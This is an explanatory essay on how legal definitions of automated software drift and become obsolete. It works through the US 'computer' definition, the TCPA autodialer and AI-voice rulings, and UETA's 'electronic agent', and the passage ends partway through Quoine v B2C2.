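# How legal definitions of automated software have aged as technology changed

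## What a legal definition of software does, and how it goes out of date

Governments have regulated automated software since the 1970s, and the laws usually start by naming what they cover. The names have included "electronic agent", "automated decision-making", "algorithmic trading" and, more recently, "AI system" and "frontier model" (a label for the most capable general AI models). Each name comes with a statutory definition, a sentence or two that sets what the term means in that law, even if it means something else in ordinary speech.

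A legal definition of software determines who must obey a law. If a law requires a licence for "automated trading software" and a bank's program falls outside the definition, the bank needs no licence, however closely the program resembles the ones that worried the lawmakers. The bank's lawyers therefore read the definition before the product launches, and sometimes before the engineers have finished designing it. A regulator reads it to learn whom it may inspect or fine, and if the bank and the regulator disagree, a judge reads it too. All of them start from the text, and American judges in particular often rely on it alone.

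### The kinds of test

Suppose a state wants to license software that turns people down for loans. Its drafters have to write a test that somebody can use to decide whether the law covers a real product. Most of the possible tests are of six kinds.

| Kind of test | Invented wording | What someone must find out to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Technique-based definition | "software that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants" | How the program works inside |
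| Function-based definition | "software that scores or rejects loan applicants, by whatever method" | What the program does |
| Human-involvement test | "software that rejects an applicant without review by an employee" | What the staff do |
| Threshold definition | "software that assesses more than 10,000 applicants a year" | A count |
| Developer-based definition | "loan software from a company with yearly revenue above $500 million" | Who made it, and that company's accounts |
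| Exclusion list | "... but not a spreadsheet or a pocket calculator" | Whether the product is on the list |

The choice of wording affects who is regulated from the first day. Under the technique-based wording, a lender that rejects exactly the same people with hand-written rules needs no licence. The function-based wording covers that lender, but it also covers a ten-line script that sends back unsigned forms. Drafters have long disagreed about whether wording that names no technology lasts longer. Thresholds and developer-based definitions rely on a proxy, a measurable feature used in place of the risk the law is meant to address. A regulator can count applicants but can't easily count unfair rejections, so a law may set a threshold at 10,000 applicants even though the 10,001st is in no more danger than the 10,000th. Real statutes tend to mix several tests in one sentence.

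### How a definition goes wrong

No definition fits its purpose exactly, even when it is new. Judged against that purpose, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers things that do not carry the risk it is meant to address, and under-inclusive if it misses things that do. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses illustrated this in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) with a classroom rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the aim is a quiet and safe park, the rule would be over-inclusive for a car that made no noise and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. It may be under-inclusive for a noisy car that hovers above the grass.

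Lawmakers often knowingly accept that a rule will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss some it should. Senators Mathias and Leahy conceded in their additional views to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), the report on an American computer crime bill, that one of the bill's bright-line rules might prove "underinclusive" on rare occasions and "overinclusive" in unusual cases. They thought other penalties and prosecutors' good sense could make up for these errors. Bennett Moses pointed out that a misfit caused by new technology is different because nobody chose it. The drafters might have worded the rule differently had they foreseen the invention.

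A gap in a legal definition can have serious results. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026), a review of 62 works on out-of-date law, describes a case in which the US Secret Service seized a computer that hosted a bulletin board, then read and deleted e-mails stored on it. The court found no breach of the wiretapping laws, because Congress had defined "electronic communication" in terms of transfer and had left out storage.

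Drift is a change in what an unchanged text covers. Technology causes it when new products fit the old words or when old products disappear. Courts and agencies also cause it when they start to read the words differently. Drift can widen or narrow a definition's coverage. The American definition of an automatic telephone dialer, written in 1991, no longer covers most of what it once did.

A firm games a definition when it deliberately arranges its product or process to fall outside the definition while the risk remains. Under the 10,000-applicant threshold, a lender might split its business between two subsidiaries that each assess 9,000 people with the same program. Bennett Moses similarly distinguished tax loopholes, which lawyers design so that a rule will miss its target, from inventions like the railway or the Internet, which nobody built to escape a law. The difference probably matters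 most when the legislature amends the definition. A gap that an invention opened by accident will stay the same while lawmakers close it, but a firm that has gamed one wording will probably try to game the next.

Finally, a definition is obsolete when it no longer covers the things lawmakers wrote the rule for. Bennett Moses gave the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed so that copyright owners would be compensated for digital copying. Digital copying then meant digital tape, so Congress designed the Act around tape. People later copied vast quantities of music over the Internet, and the Act produced no compensation for that. It remained law, and there was no real reason to repeal it, but it no longer served its purpose.

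Salvador uses the word more broadly, calling a rule obsolete when changed circumstances have made its assumptions false and made it less likely to do more good than harm. This can happen because people stop obeying the rule, because obeying it no longer achieves its aim, because the aim has lapsed, or because the rule now does damage. Judging this requires a view about what is good. The obsolescence of a definition is a narrower question and easier to check, since it depends on whether the words still cover what the drafters intended. Salvador also distinguishes obsolescence from a gap in the law, where no rule exists. An obsolete rule is still in force, so its failure is easier to overlook.

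One definition can have all these problems at once. Suppose the state adopts "software that uses machine learning to reject loan applicants without review by an employee, other than a spreadsheet". Ten years later, the popular spreadsheet programs have machine learning built in, and small lenders use them to reject applicants. The exclusion has drifted, so the definition is now under-inclusive. A large lender games the definition by hiring a clerk who approves 400 rejections an hour. The definition is also over-inclusive, because a credit union needs a licence for a harmless program that sends back unsigned forms but reads the scanned pages with machine learning. Once most lenders use such spreadsheets or hire a similar clerk, the definition is obsolete, though its wording is unchanged and the credit union still needs a licence.

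It helps to ask what the drafters of a legal definition of software wrote it for, what it covers now, and who changed its coverage. People other than legislators often make these changes.

### The American definition of "computer"

The main federal computer crime statute in the United States, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, is a real example of this. Lawyers know it as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but its definition of "computer" comes from the first version of the statute, which Congress passed in 1984. Congress' *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) only gave that definition a paragraph number and added other definitions alongside it.

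That definition describes a computer as an "electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device" that performs "logical, arithmetic, or storage functions". It also covers storage and communications facilities that operate together with such a device. It excludes the automated typewriter or typesetter, the "portable hand held calculator", and any "other similar device". In terms of the table above, it is mostly function-based, with a threshold that has no number ("high speed") and a short list of exceptions.

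It is fairly clear from the Senate Judiciary Committee's report that Congress had in mind machines on desks and in machine rooms that held other people's records. The country had about 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 and nearly 5 million by 1986, and the federal government alone ran more than 18,000 medium and large machines. In 1983 a group of teenagers known as the "414 Gang" had broken into the computer system of Memorial Sloan-Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, where they could have altered the radiation doses of 6,000 past and present patients. Congress presumably excluded the typewriter and the calculator because they were everyday office products in 1984 that processed data but had no place in a hacking statute.

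The committee rejected the suggestion that Congress should cover every conceivable computer crime, and preferred to act where there was a compelling federal interest. The new fraud and damage offences of 1986 therefore applied only to a "Federal interest computer", roughly one that the government or a financial institution used, or one of several in different states that the offender used together. This limit allowed the definition of "computer" itself to be loose. In 1994 Congress replaced the limit for offences of this kind with a requirement that the computer be used in interstate commerce or communication, which almost anything with a network connection would come to meet.

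On Halloween 2003, a transmitter operated by Rajib Mitra, a business student in Madison, Wisconsin, knocked out the city's emergency radio system, which used a computer chip to spread conversations over 20 frequencies. Mitra argued on appeal that Congress could not have meant the statute to cover a radio, since every mobile phone, cell tower and iPod would then be a computer as well. In *United States v. Mitra* (2005), Judge Easterbrook accepted that consequence. He acknowledged that radio systems of this type came to market after 1984 and that Congress had not thought of them. But he reasoned that legislators write general statutes because they know they cannot foresee what is coming, and that courts must apply the text whatever Congress did or did not imagine. As more devices gain "built-in intelligence", he wrote, "the effective scope of the statute grows".

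The exclusion list also hurt Mitra's case. Congress had exempted typewriters, typesetters and calculators, presumably to keep trivial gadgets out of the definition, but Easterbrook took the list as proof that the definition covered other devices with embedded processors.

Six years later, another federal appeals court had to decide whether an even more ordinary object, a cell phone, was a computer. Neil Kramer had pleaded guilty to transporting a minor across state lines with intent to engage in criminal sexual activity, and had used a Motorola phone to call and text the victim. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence when the offender uses a computer to facilitate such a crime, and they take their definition of "computer" from section 1030. The trial judge sentenced Kramer to 168 months and acknowledged that the sentence would have been 140 months without the computer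 provision. Kramer argued that a basic phone used only for calls and texts was not a computer.

In *United States v. Kramer*, decided in February 2011, the Eighth Circuit held that a basic cell phone was a computer. The court called the definition's language "exceedingly broad" and reasoned that it covers any device with an electronic processor, because a processor performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions whenever it does anything, including switching on. The government called no expert, but the court accepted the phone's user manual and a printout from Motorola's website as sufficient evidence. The phone kept lists of calls, stored characters for text messages, and timed each call, and the court held that the timing alone could show logical and arithmetic operations. The definition therefore covers a phone that times calls, although it excludes a pocket calculator, which only does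 arithmetic.

The court could not determine what "other similar device" meant, because it could not tell what an automated typewriter and a calculator were supposed to have in common. It also found few similarities between either of them and a modern phone. In 1984 a reader might have guessed that the two were grouped together because they were cheap, had a single purpose and held no one else's data. By 2011 they were little help in classifying new devices.

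"High speed" did not help Kramer either. The two sides disagreed about which words it modified, but the court did not decide the point because phones already processed data at least as fast as the desktop computers that existed when Congress passed the definition. A speed requirement set in 1984 without a number excludes very little today. Singapore's *Computer Misuse Act* (1993), which in its 2007 edition defines "computer" in nearly the same words, omits "high speed".

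For the hacking offences, the definition is arguably less over-inclusive than it seems. Easterbrook noted that the crime Mitra faced also required intentional and substantial damage, so it doesn't cover someone who accidentally erases the songs on an iPod. Phones also now hold the kind of records that worried the committee in 1986. The sentencing rule is harder to defend, at least for voice calls. Had Kramer made the same calls from an old wired telephone with no processor, the reasoning that added 28 months to his sentence would not have applied, though the danger to the victim would have been the same. The guidelines do require the offender to use the computer to communicate directly with the minor or the minor's carer, which excludes a computer-controlled microwave but not a phone. The Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, seems to have misjudged how broad its borrowed definition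 was. When it widened a neighbouring provision some years earlier, it explained that "computer" did not capture every Internet device, and gave Web-TV as an example.

The Eighth Circuit acknowledged that neither Congress nor the Commission may have expected the definition to include a phone, and said that any correction was up to them. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whose list of household goods containing chips (coffeemakers, toys, refrigerators) the court had quoted, endorsed the result the day of the ruling. In *What is a “Computer”?*, Kerr (2011) wrote that a cell phone "certainly" counts under the statute.

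Congress changed part of what "computer" covers when it dropped the federal-interest limit. Manufacturers made most of the other changes by putting processors into radios, phones and kitchen appliances, for reasons that had nothing to do with criminal law. Judges then declined to narrow the text, and Congress did not soon take up the invitation to narrow it. Two years after the *Kramer* decision, the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* still included its exception for the automated typewriter.

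## The "automatic telephone dialing system" of 1991

The 1984 definition of "computer" came to cover more and more devices because it described things that every processor does. In 1991 Congress defined a much narrower kind of machine and included its particular technique in the definition. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, passed that year, is the main American law against unwanted automated calls. Among other things, it restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which lawyers usually call an autodialer.

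Section 227 of title 47 of the U.S. Code defines an autodialer as equipment that has the "capacity" to do two things. It must be able "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called", to which Congress added, after a comma, "using a random or sequential number generator". It must also be able to dial those numbers. Most of the later fights over this definition concerned the word "capacity" and the phrase after the comma.

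### A machine that made up phone numbers

A sequential number generator started at a number such as 555-0100, then moved to 555-0101 and continued in order through the block. A random one generated ten digits at a time. A telemarketer using either kind needed no customer list and did not know whom the machine was calling.

Such a machine would eventually call a fire station or a hospital ward. If it dialed numbers in sequence, it could also occupy every line of a business with consecutive numbers. It reached pagers, unlisted numbers and cell phones, at a time when most cellular companies charged customers for incoming calls. Congress therefore prohibited autodialed calls to emergency lines, hospital rooms, pagers and cell phones, except in an emergency or with the "prior express consent" of the person called. It also banned using an autodialer to tie up two or more lines of one business at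 once. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully, with no cap on the total.

Some systems also held the line after the person had hung up, until the recorded message finished. *Unplanned Obsolescence*, a Michigan Law Review note that predates the Supreme Court's ruling on the definition, retells a story that Representative Marge Roukema told the House in 1991. A mother could not call an ambulance for her injured child, who survived, because an autodialer had seized her line. This danger had little to do with how the machine had picked her number. Congress addressed it in a separate technical rule that requires systems that play recordings to release the line within five seconds of receiving a signal that the person has hung up.

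### Callers move to lists

By 2003 telemarketers were placing about 104 million calls a day, and most of the industry had stopped generating random or sequential numbers to dial. It used predictive dialers, which call people from a list of likely customers and time the calls so that someone answers just as a sales agent becomes free. The industry's trade association told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that applies the Act, that random or sequential calling was no longer profitable. It therefore seems unlikely that callers adopted lists mainly to get around the definition.

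The Commission had to decide whether a predictive dialer was an autodialer. Telemarketers argued that it couldn't be, since it had no number generator. Consumer groups replied that someone who picks up the phone cannot tell whether the number dialed came from a generator or a database. The Commission agreed with the consumer groups in its 2003 order, declaring that the "basic function" of an autodialer was to "dial numbers without human intervention", and that callers should not be able to circumvent the law. Congress had defined autodialers by technique, but the Commission was now applying something close to a human-involvement test, which is not in the statutory definition. It also ruled in the same order that a text message is a "call".

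In 2008, the Commission repeated its view of predictive dialers. In a 2012 ruling on texts that confirm an opt-out, it added in a footnote that the definition covered equipment with the required capacity even if the numbers came from calling lists.

By 2015 businesses were sending calls and texts from phone apps and cloud services, and the Commission had 21 petitions asking for clarification or new rules. In response, it read "capacity" to include what a device could do after a software change. It reasoned that on a narrower reading "little or no modern dialing equipment would fit the statutory definition". The Commission did require "more than a theoretical potential", and gave a rotary-dial phone as an example of a device that failed this test. Two of the five commissioners dissented. Michael O'Rielly mocked the rotary-phone example, and Ajit Pai accused the majority of twisting the law's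 words to target useful messages from legitimate businesses.

### Every smartphone an autodialer

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the Commission's 2015 reading in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018). Nobody disputed that almost any smartphone can dial random numbers once its owner installs the right app, so Judge Srinivasan reasoned that if capacity includes what an app could add, every smartphone is an autodialer. The Commission had also held that a call could be unlawful even if the caller used none of the autodialer features. Together, these readings meant that anyone who got an acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted an invitation to a party would owe at least $500. Srinivasan called this an "eye-popping sweep". The Commission had extended to hundreds of millions of people a law passed in 1991, when Congress recorded about 30,000 telemarketing businesses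 with more than 300,000 solicitors.

Srinivasan also found that the Commission had contradicted itself. It said in some passages that an autodialer had to be able to generate numbers, but in others it counted predictive dialers that could not. It called dialing without human intervention a "basic function" of an autodialer, yet refused to say that a machine lacking this function fell outside the definition. The court said that either view of number generation might be permissible, but that the Commission could not hold both in one order.

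Once the Commission's 2015 interpretation was no longer in force, the appeals courts split three to three. The Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits required a number generator, while the Ninth, Second and Sixth accepted equipment that dialed automatically from a stored list. Judge Amy Coney Barrett, who later joined the Supreme Court, opened the Seventh Circuit's opinion by remarking that the wording was enough to make a grammarian "throw down her pen". The Congressional Research Service's *What Is An Autodialer?* had noted that Congress could settle the definition, but Congress did not change it.

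### *Facebook v. Duguid*

In 2014 Noah Duguid began to receive texts from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to his account from an unknown browser. He had never had a Facebook account, and Facebook suggested that he might have inherited the phone number of someone who did. He could not make the messages stop, so he sued on behalf of everyone in his position. Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically but did not generate them, so he could win only if the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to "produce" and not to "store".

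In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor, writing for eight justices, relied first on the series-qualifier canon, under which a modifier at the end of a parallel list normally applies to the whole list. For example, a teacher who forbids students to "complete or check" homework using online help sites is not forbidding them to complete it at all. The Court took the canon from a treatise co-written by Duguid's lawyer, Bryan Garner. "Store" and "produce" also share one object, "telephone numbers to be called", so it would be odd to apply the modifier to only one verb. The comma before the modifier supported the same reading.

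Duguid's best argument was that people don't speak of "storing" a number with a number generator. The Court conceded that the phrase was odd in ordinary speech but found it less odd in a technical context, since the Patent Office had issued patents as early as 1988 for devices that used a generator to store numbers for later dialing.

The smartphone again counted against the broad reading. Any modern phone can store and dial numbers, so on Duguid's reading its owner might owe damages for speed dialing or for an automatic reply to a text. Duguid answered that phones need a human to operate them. The Court replied that all devices need some human intervention, and declined to decide "how much automation is too much". It thereby rejected the human-intervention test that the Commission had used since 2003.

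Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority gave the canon too much weight. He gave examples of sentences that clearly don't follow it, such as one banning the hunting of "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet". The homework example works, he wrote, because everyone knows teachers want homework done. If the rule instead forbade students to "ignore or check" homework using help sites, the canon would produce nonsense. He thought researchers might one day test such canons against large databases of English prose. He closed by warning that lower courts might reduce interpretation to "a series of if-then computations".

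### Was the Court right?

The textual argument for the ruling is fairly strong even without the canon. The Court's reading also fits the neighbouring prohibitions, since a machine that makes up numbers is the kind that calls emergency lines by accident and ties up consecutive ones. In the same Act, Congress restricted recorded voices whatever equipment placed the call, which shows that it knew how to write more broadly. Reading the definition too broadly would also be costly, because damages are at least $500 for each call. Under the Act, an advertising company that ran a one-week campaign faced $1.6 billion in liability until a court reduced the award.

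The exception for consent, however, suggests that Congress expected some autodialers to call people from a list, since a caller who dials made-up numbers would have someone's consent only by chance. In 2015 Congress added an exception for collecting debts owed to the government, and debt collectors work from lists. The usual answer is that the definition depends on a machine's capacity, so a caller who dials a list with a machine able to generate numbers still needs consent. This holds only if a call counts as autodialed when the generator plays no part in it. The D.C. Circuit left that question open in 2018 because nobody had raised it.

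The word "store" is also a problem because a machine that uses a generator to store numbers has presumably produced them as well, so the word adds almost nothing. The Court replied that Congress may have included both "store" and "produce" as a precaution, even if they overlap.

*Unplanned Obsolescence* proposed a compromise: a device that currently stores and dials numbers would count as an automatic telephone dialing system, except in ordinary smartphone use. This would have kept the law useful against list dialers. But the smartphone exception has no basis in the law's text, and someone would have had to decide what ordinary use is.

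Whether the definition is now obsolete depends on what Congress meant it to do. The 1991 findings described both "intrusive, nuisance calls" in general and the special dangers of random and sequential dialing. Callers have largely stopped dialing made-up numbers, perhaps because the rule worked or perhaps because the practice was dying anyway. As protection against nuisance calls, however, the definition had stopped working by about 2003, and the Commission's interpretation hid this for 15 years. Duguid's lawyers called the number generator a "senescent technology". The Court accepted that the generator, and perhaps the Act, might be senescent, but said his quarrel was with Congress. Amanda Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, likewise described the generator as obsolescent.

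### The footnote, and the states

Plaintiffs' lawyers found one opening in the opinion, a footnote in which Sotomayor tried to explain what "store" adds to the definition. She suggested that an autodialer might use a random number generator to decide the order in which to pick numbers from a "preproduced list". A lot of marketing software shuffles or numbers a customer list before contacting the people on it. If that made the software an autodialer, the definition would again cover list dialers.

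Appeals courts rejected the idea that a program is an autodialer if it uses a number generator only to select or order telephone numbers from an existing list. In *Beal v. Outfield Brew House* (2022), the Eighth Circuit considered a program that bars used to text promotions to randomly chosen customers, and held that picking a number at random does not produce one. Later that year, in *Borden v. eFinancial*, the Ninth Circuit held that the generator must create telephone numbers, not merely order a list of numbers that people had typed into a web form. The Second Circuit agreed in *Soliman v. Subway* (2024), a case about promotional texts. Plaintiffs had relied on a footnote in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), but that footnote rested on a brief about an old patent, in which the list itself had come from a generator.

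In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), the Third Circuit took up the question that the D.C. Circuit had left open. It ruled for a student loan company because the company had not used a number generator to place the calls, whether or not its system was capable of using one. This reading protects smartphone owners, but it also weakens the usual answer to the argument from consent.

Litigation under the Act has continued. Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of telemarketing disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. By 2026 courts were also interpreting other old terms in the Act. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, in which the Seventh Circuit held that people cannot sue over texts under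 the provision on do-not-call violations, because a text is not a "telephone call".

Some states wrote their own wording. Florida's amended telemarketing law took effect in July 2021, three months after *Duguid*. It required written consent for sales calls that involved "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers", and let recipients sue for $500. The law neither defined the phrase nor mentioned number generators. Because of the "or", a program that only dialed numbers from a list seemed to qualify, and a wave of class actions followed. In May 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and", so the system must both select and dial the numbers. It also required recipients of unwanted texts to reply "STOP" and wait 15 days before suing. Oklahoma and Maryland had by then adopted close copies of Florida's earlier wording. Florida's wording is still broader than the federal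 definition, though it remains unclear when a program "selects" a number that a person has put on a list.

### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

The same 1991 Act restricts the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to both home and cell phones. Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded", and the phrase has aged much better than the autodialer definition.

In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. Within weeks the FCC unanimously adopted a ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). It concluded that AI-generated voices are "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them", so callers who use one need prior consent. Twenty-six state attorneys general had supported this reading, and no commenter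 opposed it. The Commission also drew on its 2020 decision about soundboards, systems in which a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play. That decision held that the agent's presence on the line did not exempt these calls from the rules.

This was a much smaller stretch than the one in 2003. "Artificial" describes the sound the listener hears, however it is produced, so the word covers new speech software without the regulator's help. The Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the Commission's readings of the Act, but the Ninth Circuit had already accepted in 2023 that the phrase can include a humanlike sound generated by artificial intelligence. Plaintiffs have begun to test the point. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in Texas against a Michigan-based law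 firm and two affiliates that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients.

The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" is too broad because it covers calls by people with speech disabilities who use a synthetic voice to phone a friend. In August 2024 the Commission proposed an exemption for such calls. It is arguably unclear whether the phrase covers a live salesperson when software alters their accent in real time. It doesn't cover text messages, which have no voice.

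In the same August 2024 proposal, the FCC also proposed a definition of an "AI-generated call". It covered voice or text made with "computational technology or other machine learning, including predictive algorithms, and large language models". Read literally, "computational technology" could include a 1991 answering machine with a chip in it. The Commission asked whether the wording was too broad or too narrow, and whether it needed a definition at all when the term "artificial" already covered such calls. The proposed disclosure rule for texts would apply only if the sender used an autodialer as the Act defines it, which after *Duguid* would exclude nearly all commercial texting.

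### Three callers

Suppose an Indiana roofing company wants to sell repairs to cell phone owners who have not consented to its calls. It could use any of three systems.

| System | Autodialer, on the Commission's 2003 reading | Autodialer, after *Duguid* | Artificial or prerecorded voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1991 dialer that counts through a block of numbers and plays a recording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
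| Software that dials past customers from a list and connects them to a salesperson | Yes | No | No |
| An AI agent that studies customer records, chooses whom to call and talks in a synthetic voice | Yes | Probably not | Yes, on the Commission's 2024 ruling |

The AI agent does more of the salesperson's job than either of the other systems, since it chooses whom to call and does the talking, but the Act covers it only because it talks. Neither phrase would apply if the agent chose the customers and handed each answered call to a human, or if it sent texts instead. Since Indiana is in the Seventh Circuit, *Steidinger* would also prevent recipients of the texts from suing under the do-not-call provision.

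The third row includes "probably" because the Supreme Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to use a number generator but did not say how readily available that capacity must be. Judge Srinivasan had suggested asking how much it takes to make a device work as an autodialer, from flipping a switch to rebuilding it. An AI agent that can write and run short programs could generate a block of consecutive phone numbers on request. On a literal reading, that might make it an autodialer even while it calls from a list, much as the 2015 order made every smartphone an autodialer. A court that followed *Panzarella* would avoid this result by checking whether the agent had used a generator to place the call.

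## The "electronic agent" of 1999

By the late 1990s, American lawmakers needed to define automated software for commerce as well as for stopping nuisance calls. Businesses wanted their computers to buy and sell for them, but it was unclear whether a contract would be enforceable if no person had agreed to it.

In July 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts statutes for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), usually called UETA. It was meant to remove legal obstacles to electronic commerce, such as the more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled paper cheques. The drafters wanted electronic deals to be as good as paper ones but left the rest of contract law alone, stressing that the act was "NOT a general contracting statute". Every state except New York has since adopted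 it.

### Two versions of one definition

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently" to start an action or to respond to electronic records or performances. The program may do this "in whole or in part", but it must do so "without review or action by an individual". The definition depends on what the technology does and whether a person is involved.

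The drafters gave two examples in their official comments. In the first, an online shop called Bookseller.com automatically takes and confirms a customer's order. In the second, a carmaker's computer detects that its stock of a part has fallen to a set level and orders more from a supplier's computer, which accepts if the order is within the supplier's limits. Large companies had been exchanging orders this way for years, a practice called "electronic data interchange".

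In 2000 Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, which UETA mostly supersedes in states that have adopted it. E-SIGN's definition of "electronic agent" is nearly identical to UETA's but adds "at the time of the action or response" at the end.

The extra words in the federal definition specify when a human's involvement counts. Suppose the bookseller's manager reviews the day's orders every evening. A lawyer could argue that, on a literal reading of UETA, the program is not an electronic agent, because an individual has reviewed what it did. Under the federal wording, the evening check is irrelevant because nobody reviewed the order when the program accepted it. The UETA drafters probably meant the same thing, since they described a program that acts "without further attention" once somebody has switched it on.

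The difference matters more for AI agents, which people tend to supervise loosely. If a user sets a budget, lets the agent buy something and reads the receipt days later, the agent clearly qualifies as an electronic agent under the federal definition. If the user had approved the purchase before the agent made it, the agent would arguably not be an electronic agent for the purchase itself, though the phrase "in whole or in part" would still cover the searching it did alone.

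### Contracts that nobody knew about

Under section 14 of UETA, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, for example when a customer clicks "I agree" on a website. The drafters explained that the section defeats any claim that a contract fails because no human intended it when it was formed. They wrote that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

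A contract also needs parties. Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent. The carmaker's computer has no legal standing, so the order it sends is the carmaker's order. E-SIGN, the federal act, is more guarded. As the law firm Proskauer noted in an analysis of AI agents, it makes a contract formed by an electronic agent valid so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not explain when an action is attributable.

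The validity rule has aged well. Section 14 does not depend on how a program makes its choice, so a language model that picks and books a hotel can form a contract as easily as a stock-control program could in 1999. Proskauer thought that AI agents arguably meet both definitions. The definition's wording has also needed little change. Vermont enacted it in 2003, and the text in Vermont Statutes Online's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, current through the 2026 session, is still identical to the 1999 definition.

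### A tool with preset programming

In their comment on the definition, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool. They reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also assumed that an electronic agent could act only "within the technical strictures of its preset programming".

The drafters wrote that, within the useful life of the act, developments in artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison about computers that could learn from experience and alter their own instructions. If that happened, they wrote, courts could "construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

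This was good foresight, but the definition is the part that needs the least interpretation, because a program that learns is still a computer program that acts without review. Learning instead weakens the reason for holding the user responsible. A carmaker that told its computer to reorder when 500 tyres were left had chosen that number, but a person who asks an AI agent for "a good hotel in New York" has not chosen the hotel, and neither have the engineers who trained the model. The drafters did not suggest what courts should do about this. A court could keep treating the user as responsible, release the user from the contract, or shift the loss to the developer, and it could cite the comment in support of any of these.

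### Not an agent in the law of agency

The word "agent" is misleading here, because UETA's drafters borrowed it from the law of agency without that law's rules. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, within limits the principal sets. If an agent exceeds those limits when buying something, the principal can usually refuse the deal, unless the principal led the seller to think the agent had the authority or accepts the purchase afterwards. The agent also owes the principal loyalty and care, and may have to pay for the damage. UETA's electronic agent is a machine, which can't owe a duty or pay compensation.

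Proskauer gave several examples of purchasing errors by AI tools. In one, a user asks for running shoes under $100, and the tool buys a pair from Britain for £250. In another, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and receives 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. If a human assistant had bought the shoes, the user could argue that the assistant had no authority to spend that much. Software is not a separate person who can exceed their authority, and under section 9 the order is the user's own act.

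The user might then turn to the company that built the tool. Proskauer expected courts to look first at that company's terms of service, and early makers of AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did. A court can refuse to enforce such terms if the maker hid them or if they are grossly unfair. Otherwise, the user would generally bear the risk.

Proskauer also noticed a flaw in how the drafters explained intention. The drafters traced intention to the "programing and use" of the machine, as if the same person did both. That was roughly true of the carmaker, which set its own reorder levels. But a developer might program a shopping agent to favour a partner's shop when the user wants the lowest price, and the comment does not help a court decide whose intention the purchase expressed.

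### The error rule

The drafters wrote UETA's rule on mistakes, section 10, for a person at a keyboard. If an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, and the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it, the individual can avoid the consequences. To do so, the individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy whatever arrived as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. The drafters wanted to encourage shops to use a "confirmation screen", which shows the customer the order before it goes through.

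The rule covers only errors made by people. The comments contrast two cases. In one, a buyer who wants 100 widgets types 1,000. In the other, the buyer orders 100, but the buyer's own computer system changes the figure to 1,000. The second case closely resembles an AI agent misreading its instructions. The drafters called an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and left the result to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error and only one of them followed it.

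Some recent accounts read section 10 more generously. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a review of AI shopping tools by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, suggests that people may be able to avoid transactions made by an AI agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. This is true if a shopper mistypes an order to a shop's own chatbot, but it is hard to reconcile with the official comments if the shopper's own agent made the error.

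The confirmation screen has also aged. In 1999 a shop could assume that a customer would see "1,000 widgets" and notice the extra zero. When an AI agent does the shopping, only the agent may see the screen, and if it has misunderstood the order, it will probably confirm the mistake. The shop can then do what the drafters wanted without helping the user.

### *Quoine v B2C2*: asking what the programmer knew

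Section 10 leaves most machine errors to the law of mistake, under which the outcome usually depends on what the other side knew. If a seller meant $1,500 but wrote $15, a buyer who knew that cannot hold the seller to the lower price. Singapore's highest court had to apply this idea to two computer programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did most of the market-making on it, placing standing offers to buy and sell. B2C2, another market-maker, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. The software relied on the exchange's list of orders to calculate its own prices. In case the list ran empty, Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

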